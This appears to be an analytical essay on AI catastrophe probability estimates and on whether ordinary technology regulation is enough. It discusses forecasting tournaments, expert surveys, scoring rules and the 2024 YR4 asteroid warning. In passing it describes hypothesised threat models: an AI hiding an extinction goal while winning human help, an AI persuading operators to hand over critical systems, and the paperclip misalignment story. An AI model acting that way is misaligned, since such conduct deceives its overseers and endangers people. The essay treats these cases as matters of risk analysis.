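# Low AI catastrophe estimates and the case for ordinary technology regulation

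## What is the argument, and how low are the low estimates?

Governments regulate most technologies through existing agencies and laws. Medicines agencies approve drugs, aviation authorities certify aircraft, and courts order manufacturers to pay for injuries their products cause. For several years, policymakers have argued over whether this approach is enough for artificial intelligence (AI), or whether the companies that build the most capable systems need separate controls. Much of the disagreement concerns AI catastrophe, which here means an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or ends humanity's control of its future. Some researchers and company heads put its probability at 10% or more. Others put it at a few percent or far less, or say that nobody can know it. Many of them conclude that governments should regulate AI much as they regulate other technologies.

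Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for that conclusion, first at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend addressing catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make matters worse. They attach no probabilities to their predictions.

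### The argument and the objection

The case for ordinary regulation draws on several writers, few of whom hold every part of it. In premises, it runs:

1. An AI catastrophe is unlikely.
2. Strict limits on the development of AI are costly and carry risks of their own.
3. Existing regulators, together with resilience, can deal with the harms that are likely.
4. Ordinary technology regulation is therefore enough.

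Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues that extinction, at least, is unlikely. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes how a team of three looked for ways AI could kill every human being with nuclear weapons, pathogens or a changed climate. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people. The team did find two routes that could work in principle: a combination of engineered pathogens with near-total lethality, and the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases. For either, an AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, win human help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society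 had collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

That exercise set a high bar, though. If AI started a nuclear war and half of humanity survived, it would not count as extinction, but it would still be a catastrophe in any ordinary sense of the word.

Vermeer argues that shutting down AI development makes sense only for people who care little about its benefits, and that most people care a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Part of their reasoning concerns nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who may build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls or bans on open models (models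 that anyone can download and run). In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they describe nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Once one group has evaded licensing with a dangerous model, the licence protects nobody, but defences in many separate places, such as hospitals, banks and software firms, would still be in place.

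In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In the essay on extraordinary intervention, the two authors are less relaxed. They tell policymakers to invest heavily in resilience or face having to take more onerous and less effective measures. So they are calling for a good deal of new effort, though not for a new licence.

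People in this debate often conflate three claims: that the risk is low, that nobody can know how large it is, and that strict rules would do more harm than good. Any one of them could be true while the others are false. Vermeer's work bears on the first claim. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the other two, since they hold that probability estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

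Critics answer that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is far above the risk regulators accept from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. A government that treated AI as it treats those industries would therefore impose strict controls even if it accepted a low estimate.

The principle behind this reply, which the philosopher Huw Price states in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, applied the same reasoning to a survey of AI experts that his group published in June 2026. He said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that risks as large as those the experts reported would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

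Someone who raises this objection can grant that catastrophe is unlikely but deny that this settles the matter. The strength of the objection depends on how low the estimates are. It is serious if the risk is one in a hundred, but it would be weak if the risk were one in a hundred billion.

### Ordinary, sector-based and frontier regulation

Ordinary technology regulation means governing AI with the tools governments use for most technologies: sector regulators, product rules, liability and standards. It does not include licences or limits on developing AI itself. For example, if driver-assistance software causes a crash, the injured person can sue the carmaker under the same product liability law that covers a faulty brake.

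This approach includes sector-based regulation, in which the regulator of each field oversees the AI used there. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews software that detects disease in medical scans because the software is a medical device, whatever the size of the underlying model.

Frontier regulation sets rules for the developers of the most capable models, however people later use those models. California's bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have placed basic safety requirements on such developers. While the bill was pending, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the legal site Lawfare defended it as a small step in the right direction. It argued that an uncertain technology with a substantial risk of catastrophe calls for precaution now, and that a wait-and-see policy could delay meaningful limits until far too late.

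The difference between frontier regulation and nonproliferation matters for the second premise. A ban on open models affects every researcher and company that would have used them, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good grounds for calling that harmful. A duty to test a model before release, or to keep a written safety plan, falls on a handful of large firms, so evidence that bans are harmful and brittle does not show that testing duties are too.

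### The tournament of 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and best-executed attempt so far to forecast such risks, and people on both sides quote its results. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other fields. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurately forecasting short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics.

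Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so the organisers instead used what they call reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer the prediction came.

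The AI questions concerned two events. In one, AI causes the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years. In the other, AI causes extinction or cuts the world's population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
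| Over 10% of humans die | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, and *AI as Normal Technology* points out that their lower quartile was so small that it looks like zero on the organisers' chart. The AI experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

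Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, left both camps about where they had started. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller format with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

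One result from the tournament supports the low estimates. Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates than their peers. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and that both groups predicted the experts about equally well. This considerably weakens the evidence, because a small community whose members have often discussed these questions together might do well on such a test without knowing more about AI.

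The superforecasters' low figure also rested in part on doubt that very advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 of them to suppose that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as deeply. Their median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The median for the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the size of each increase is approximate. The superforecasters' 1% is the same figure that critics use in their objection.

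That makes the later accuracy check important. By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and four of them measured AI progress. Three were about language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, AI experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

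The experts were more accurate on AI, although they too had expected slower progress than occurred. This does not show that 3% is nearer the truth than 0.38%. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The institute also found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risk. The check does weaken one reason for the lowest forecasts, the expectation that AI would advance slowly. It does not affect other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing people who live in remote places.

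The superforecasters did not treat a low probability as a reason to do nothing. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major threats to humanity, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share. The question was about where to spend effort, not which laws to pass. Still, a forecaster can consistently believe that AI is well under 1% likely to cause human extinction and that the world does too little to prevent it.

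### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which periodically polls AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers to a survey run between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question was again about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than 10% of people within five years. This time respondents answered under two assumptions about technical progress by 2030.

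In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, and the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress raised the estimate about twelvefold for 2030 and fivefold for 2050 and 2100. An expert who gives a low estimate in this survey may therefore mostly be predicting that AI will develop slowly.

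Combining the two sets of figures requires knowing how likely the panel considers rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has had to correct its wording on this point, as recorded in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The survey question asked members to predict the panel's later judgement rather than give their own probability.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher numbers. This is the study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland on which Thompson was commenting. The researchers consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, participants anonymously gave ratings and reasons, read each other's reasons, and could revise their answers. The panel included staff of national AI safety institutes, academics, officials and risk managers from financial firms, according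 to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks within their expertise.

For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 was at least 10%, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations, which the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, both fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

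These figures are mostly not comparable with the tournament's estimates for 2030, because the two studies defined "catastrophic" differently. They are sixty times the AI experts' 0.35% and two thousand times the superforecasters' 0.01%, but the Delphi study counted any outcome that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina passed the $100 billion threshold in 2005. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues give this difference as a reason why the two sets of numbers are hard to compare. The five risks that stayed above 10% even with mitigations included environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, which few people would expect to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030.

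The Delphi figures are also means, which a minority of very high answers can raise, whereas the tournament's figures are medians. The 24 categories overlap, so their figures can't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the researchers did not estimate. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk expect serious trouble within five years. It provides little evidence about AI catastrophe in the sense of mass death or loss of control, and Thompson's comparison with nuclear power and aviation should be read with that limit in mind.

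The institute's panel gave very different estimates depending on how the event was defined. Asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts' figure is twelve to sixty times the 1% to 5% they gave for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, though a headline might call either event an AI disaster. In 2022, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction, but here they were slightly more confident than experts that AI will cause a large accident or attack. This fits the third premise well, because the harms that both groups consider likely are the ones resilience is meant to address.

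Estimates from named individuals vary more than those from any panel. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, while others who give such numbers mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Axios gives no end date for any of the three estimates. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess."

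Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is at the other end. He also calls every such figure a wild guess, but considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." That could still mean a 1% chance, since the superforecasters of 2022 put the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%. Hadshar lists a more definite estimate from James Fodor, a critic of arguments about superintelligence, who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, or one in 200,000.

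If a low estimate is a few percent or less, the low estimates include the AI experts' 3% for extinction, the superforecasters' 0.38%, the sceptics' 0.12% and Fodor's 0.0005%. The largest of these is 6,000 times the smallest, so two people can agree that the risk is low and still disagree greatly about its size.

The format of the question can change answers even more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes an experiment that the institute ran alongside its tournament. A sample of 912 college graduates, answering in percentages, gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers showed members of the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.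 titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen, and notes that the percentage format may also bias answers upward, since people using it rarely go below 1%. Trained forecasters may be less affected than these members of the public, but the experiment is a reason not to put much weight on whether a survey median is 0.4% or 3%.

A low forecast is also hard to use as an argument against special rules because it already reflects what the forecaster expects governments to do. One reason tournament teams gave for low estimates was that AI regulation would succeed in reducing the risk. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel likewise expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. These forecasters are predicting low risk with effective regulation, so citing their predictions as proof that the regulation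 is unnecessary would be circular. Saeri and colleagues did ask for separate answers with and without new mitigations, which is the comparison a policymaker needs.

### Cumulative and yearly probability

All the survey figures above give the cumulative chance that something happens before a stated date. Safety regulators usually set limits per year or per hour of operation, so comparing the two requires converting one into the other.

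If the chance of an event is the same every year, call it h, then the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative probability P is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n, and so h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

When the total probability P is small, the annual risk h is very nearly P divided by the number of years n. A 1% chance of catastrophe over 75 years is about 1 in 7,500 a year, and a 1% chance over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk every year from 2022 to 2100 would add up to 54%. People who say "a one percent risk" without giving a time period could mean any of these.

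The table applies the formula to the main estimates, counting from the date of each survey.

| Source | Event | Group | Cumulative estimate | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Hadshar | Extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Hadshar | Over 10% of humans die | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% by 2100 | 1 in 3,600 |
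| Hadshar | Over 10% of humans die | AI experts, 2022 | 12% by 2100 | 1 in 600 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of humans die | Experts, 2026, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of humans die | Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 1 in 700 |
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion, or equivalent | Experts on dangerous capabilities, 2025 | 21.5% by 2030 | 1 in 21 |

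An average of this kind assumes that the danger is spread evenly over time, which none of the forecasters believed. The superforecasters' extinction figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 8 million up to 2030, 1 in 67,000 between 2030 and 2050, and 1 in 14,000 after that. These rates are approximate because they come from subtracting one median from another, but the pattern is clear enough. For the AI experts of 2022, the danger peaks earlier, at about 1 in 1,900 a year between 2030 and 2050, and then declines somewhat. On the superforecasters' view, a regulator in the 2020s faces a tiny yearly risk that grows several hundred times larger by mid-century. By contrast, the experts of 2026, assuming rapid progress, put the risk at 1% by the end of 2030, which works out at about 1 in 450 a year starting now.

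## Does the argument depend on a low number, or on distrust of all the numbers?

The case for ordinary regulation assumes that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability for one. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, and they call this the median outcome. A median outcome is the middle of the range of possibilities, so someone could accept it and still see a 1% or even a 10% chance of something far worse.

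They also reject other people's figures as a guide to policy. In their 2024 essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they accept forecasts of human extinction from AI as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies, and they favour forecasting nearer-term outcomes, such as AI's effect on the labour market. They object to governments restricting AI based on an estimated probability of extinction.

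Without a low estimate, their conclusion has to depend on the harm restrictions would do and a view about which side has to prove its case.

### Where a probability could come from

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a set of past cases that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement, but AI as Normal Technology suggests that for car accidents the choice might shift the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studied superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could count as one more failed negotiation, or one more country leaving an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor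 answer that people can't learn from any of these whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether its makers would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it partly does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests, with a few assumptions from physics, indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have assumed that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, and estimated how much computation a brain does. Even if both steps were sound, the result would have no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a system.

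That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that answers in the 2022 tournament still differed by more than a hundredfold after months of debate. They also cite the participants' written reasons. Some imagined an AI persuading operators to hand over critical systems. Others imagined one cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or leaving for space and ignoring humans. Anybody could speculate like this, and training in forecasting does not help much when there is so little evidence to weigh. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement where many people worry about extinction.

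Most of this seems right as a description of the evidence, but it is less clear that a government should therefore ignore the forecasts. Forecasters reply that an official who refuses to choose between 1% and 0.01% still has to decide whether to act, and that calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is also an estimate, though one that nobody can check later. Numbers can also show where people disagree. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and both say how their estimates would change after an AI-assisted attack blacked out a whole country. If the first would raise the estimate a thousandfold and the second would hardly change it, the second person was probably expecting such attacks already.

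Changes in a forecast can be informative even when its level is not. Experts surveyed in 2026 gave estimates at least five times higher when they assumed rapid progress. A government that believes neither set of estimates could still take the difference as a reason to watch how fast AI is improving. The difference also justifies continuing to survey forecasters, but it does not make any particular estimate reliable enough to justify a licensing law.

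### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

Forecasters who cannot show a calculation might still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that a track record doesn't help with very rare events, and they give a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G predict two long lists of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

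The answer depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.001, and forecaster F gives it 0.001 while forecaster G gives it 0.01. The event will almost certainly not happen, in which case G will do worse than F by about 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.009 on the logarithmic score. Both gaps are tiny, but the Brier gap is much smaller because squaring a small number makes it even smaller.

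G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, about one event in a hundred. Averaged over all events, F's advantage per forecast is about ε²/4 on the logarithmic score and ε³/3 on the Brier score. Luck can easily hide an advantage that small. A single score has a variance of roughly 0.1, so the average of N scores typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/N). F's advantage, d, is detectable only when it exceeds that error, so N must be greater than 0.1/d².

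| Score | F's average advantage (d) | Forecasts needed (0.1/d²) | How the number grows as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | about 160 million | as 1/ε⁴ |
| Brier | 0.00000033 | about 900 billion | as 1/ε⁶ |

This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's figures of about a hundred million and about a trillion. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare events, nobody could detect it from the forecaster's record.

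That conclusion is too strong, because much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events to predict. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. By a similar calculation, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would then be enough under either score. A test using only rare events would need far fewer. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and those forecasts are right, the probability that none of the events happens is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

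So a habit of overestimating rare events can be detected, at least in principle. But a forecaster who did well on 300 questions about floods and bank failures might still have no idea whether AI will escape human control. This is the problem of the missing reference class again, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position much better than the arithmetic does.

They also argue that scoring rules push forecasters upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster will sensibly report the high end of the range. In a footnote to the essay, they say more carefully that the rules reward people for reporting the mean of what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true risk is one in a million or 1%. The mean is about 0.5%, which is near the top of the range but isn't inflated,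 because it is the chance of catastrophe for someone who must act before learning which of the two is true.

### The concession about one percent

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that, with billions of lives at stake, the expected harm from even a 1% risk is so high that governments should raise spending on the problem by orders of magnitude and consider "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". They say this to explain why it matters so much that the estimates have no method behind them. They agree with their critics about what a credible 1% estimate would imply, but disagree about whether anyone has grounds to believe it.

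Another passage hints at what Narayanan and Kapoor would call a low number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They comment that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which would put an optimist's figure near 0.015%. Even the low estimate from the median superforecaster of 2022, a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, would be about 25 times too high.

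Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ordinary regulation therefore depends on the estimates being untrustworthy, which supports it less than a low estimate would. An unreliable high estimate is no evidence of high risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Nobody has measured the suspected upward bias, and unless it is very large, the true risk could as easily be above the forecasts as below them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and don't discuss them.

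A reader commenting under the essay also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk if nobody can forecast it. They concede part of the point in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they describe the consequences of every policy, including inaction, as uncertain in both direction and size. There they argue from mechanisms, saying that restrictions leave fewer companies able to build strong models, so more systems share the same flaws and fewer defenders have good tools. It is reasonable to argue from mechanisms without a probability, but people who fear a loss of control do so too, and Narayanan and Kapoor cannot accept this kind of reasoning from only one side.

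*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) extends this distrust to reassuring predictions. It says that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the flood of AI manipulation that many expected in elections had not arrived. It calls for institutions to prepare for surprises and give up "the false comfort of prediction". This is more consistent than distrusting only the alarming forecasts, but its claim that societies will have time to adapt still depends on a forecast that AI will take decades to spread through the economy.

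### Writers who do claim that the risk is low

Others' arguments depend on the first premise. Milton Mueller has studied information technology policy for four decades and had never seen people hail a technology as a harbinger of doom before AI, according to Georgia Tech, his university. In a paper on the threat for the Journal of Cyber Policy, he concluded that society shapes how far AI can go. He thinks the right policy depends on the particular application. He complains that people absorbed in how AI works are "not very good at placing it into a social and historical context."

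Mueller's position, like Vermeer's study of how AI might kill everyone, is about what AI could do in the world, not about the quality of forecasts. Critics can challenge it directly by describing a way AI might escape society's control or by pointing to a case in which it did. If the position holds up, it supports ordinary regulation by giving a reason to think catastrophe is improbable, which an attack on forecasting cannot do.

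An advocate of ordinary regulation may use either argument, but anyone who says that all the forecasts are worthless can't then cite the superforecasters' 0.38% as reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to doing both in AI as Normal Technology when they say that, if one must trust some of the figures, one should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. They cite research in which trained forecasters did better than specialists, but the AI experts did better than the superforecasters on the tournament's few questions about AI progress that now have answers.

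### Who has to prove what

Unreliable forecasts do not show that AI is safe, so much depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on political philosophy to place it on those who want restrictions. They write in AI as Normal Technology that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." A government that bans open models owes an explanation to the people who can no longer use them, and a forecaster's guess of 3% is a weak one.

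The later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates policies that restrict freedom, such as a licence to develop certain models, from policies that don't, such as paying for better defences. It also cites the fight over California's SB 1047. Some opponents of the bill were companies protecting their own interests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the scholars who opposed it did so mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people with very different values can accept, and that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be false.

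A rule like this has considerable merit, because without one, anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster could demand a ban on almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an alien landing. If they announced an 80% chance of one within ten years, nobody would change the law before asking for evidence.

But the people who would bear the risk can be reasonable too. A person who believes that AI has a 5% chance of killing her children can object to bearing that risk just because a company believes the chance is nil. Both beliefs are controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that state coercion needs a stronger justification than private activity does. That is a respectable view, but governments routinely stop private parties from endangering others, and in some fields they put the burden of proof on the producer. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine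 is safe enough before selling it. Whether AI developers should be in the same position is the question in dispute, so a default in their favour needs to be defended.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is also a much weaker objection to light duties than to bans, because a light duty restricts freedom far less. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers.

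### Speculative risk

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Early in 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected imperfect measurements. By contrast, an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, and better measurement would not remove much of the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and further observation or research could settle whether it is zero.

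Their main example is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users with disastrous results. They discuss the philosophers' story of an AI that keeps making paperclips until it has consumed everything people need to live. For that to happen, an organisation would have to give enormous power to a system that takes instructions absurdly literally. They expect such a system to fail much earlier, for instance by stealing paperclips when somebody sends it to the shop. Research can test whether that expectation holds for the systems companies build.

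In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect very fast AI progress deny that forecasting nuclear war is different in kind from forecasting an AI catastrophe. They argue that someone with complete foreknowledge would give either event a probability of 0% or 100%, and that for both, facts now unknown could settle the matter, such as a leader's secret plans or how future AI systems behave. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one.

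They are right that the boundary is blurred, but their figures also show that the problem is much worse for AI. The top of that Metaculus range is 2.5 times the bottom, while the same ratio for the AI experts' extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament was 48. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is the harder case but calls the difference a matter of degree.

Its second objection is that, even if the category made sense, giving speculative risks less attention would be a mistake. The example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described one camp that extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, and another, the "base-raters", who noted that the world usually changes slowly and doubted the worst scenarios, even if they could not say exactly why. Waiting until the danger was indisputable would have meant waiting too long. One example proves little, and the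 writers also mention the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. But their case against treating deep uncertainty as safety does not depend on how often such alarms come true.

The AI Futures Project also says that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly. They count the erosion of social trust among the serious risks of AI, though there is no precise model of how AI might cause it and people disagree about whether it will. A rule to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would also restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. Still, the AI Futures Project's criticism doesn't fully apply to what Narayanan and Kapoor propose. It reads them as telling policymakers not to focus on speculative risks, while conceding that they never explicitly recommend this. They recommend making it a major goal of policy to reduce uncertainty, by funding research on risks and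 monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

### What happened with asteroid 2024 YR4

We can use their own example of asteroids to check how governments treat a speculative risk. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) sets out the fixed thresholds both have had since that year. IAWN issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The agencies start planning possible space missions at the same probability if the object is larger than 50 metres and could arrive within 50 years. Preparations on the ground begin above 10%, for objects over 20 metres that could arrive within 20 years. The two bodies describe the 1% figure as a compromise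 between alarming people too much and warning them too late.

A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. On 29 January 2025, with the chance of impact at 1.3%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). IAWN estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across and that blast damage could reach 50 kilometres from the point of impact. Such an impact could devastate a city but would not threaten humanity. The UN's space office then notified every member state. Romana Kofler recounts in *Near Earth Asteroids* that no asteroid had met the criteria for a warning before.

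The agencies then decided only to keep watching. According to SMPAG, they concluded on 31 January that it was too early for immediate action, and on 5 February, with the probability at 1.6%, that it was premature to recommend specific missions. The warning network planned to issue another formal notice if the chance rose above 10% or fell below 1% (IAWN, 2025). It peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later, further observations had brought it down to 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) declared the danger over. A 4% chance of hitting the Moon remained until astronomers ruled that out too, using James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports.

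The risk was speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and its true value was very likely zero, yet it led to an official warning to every government in the UN. That counts against using "speculative" to mean "safe to ignore", especially as the worst outcome here was far smaller than an AI catastrophe. But governments responded to the 3% chance almost entirely by gathering evidence, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI, and nobody had to give up any freedom.

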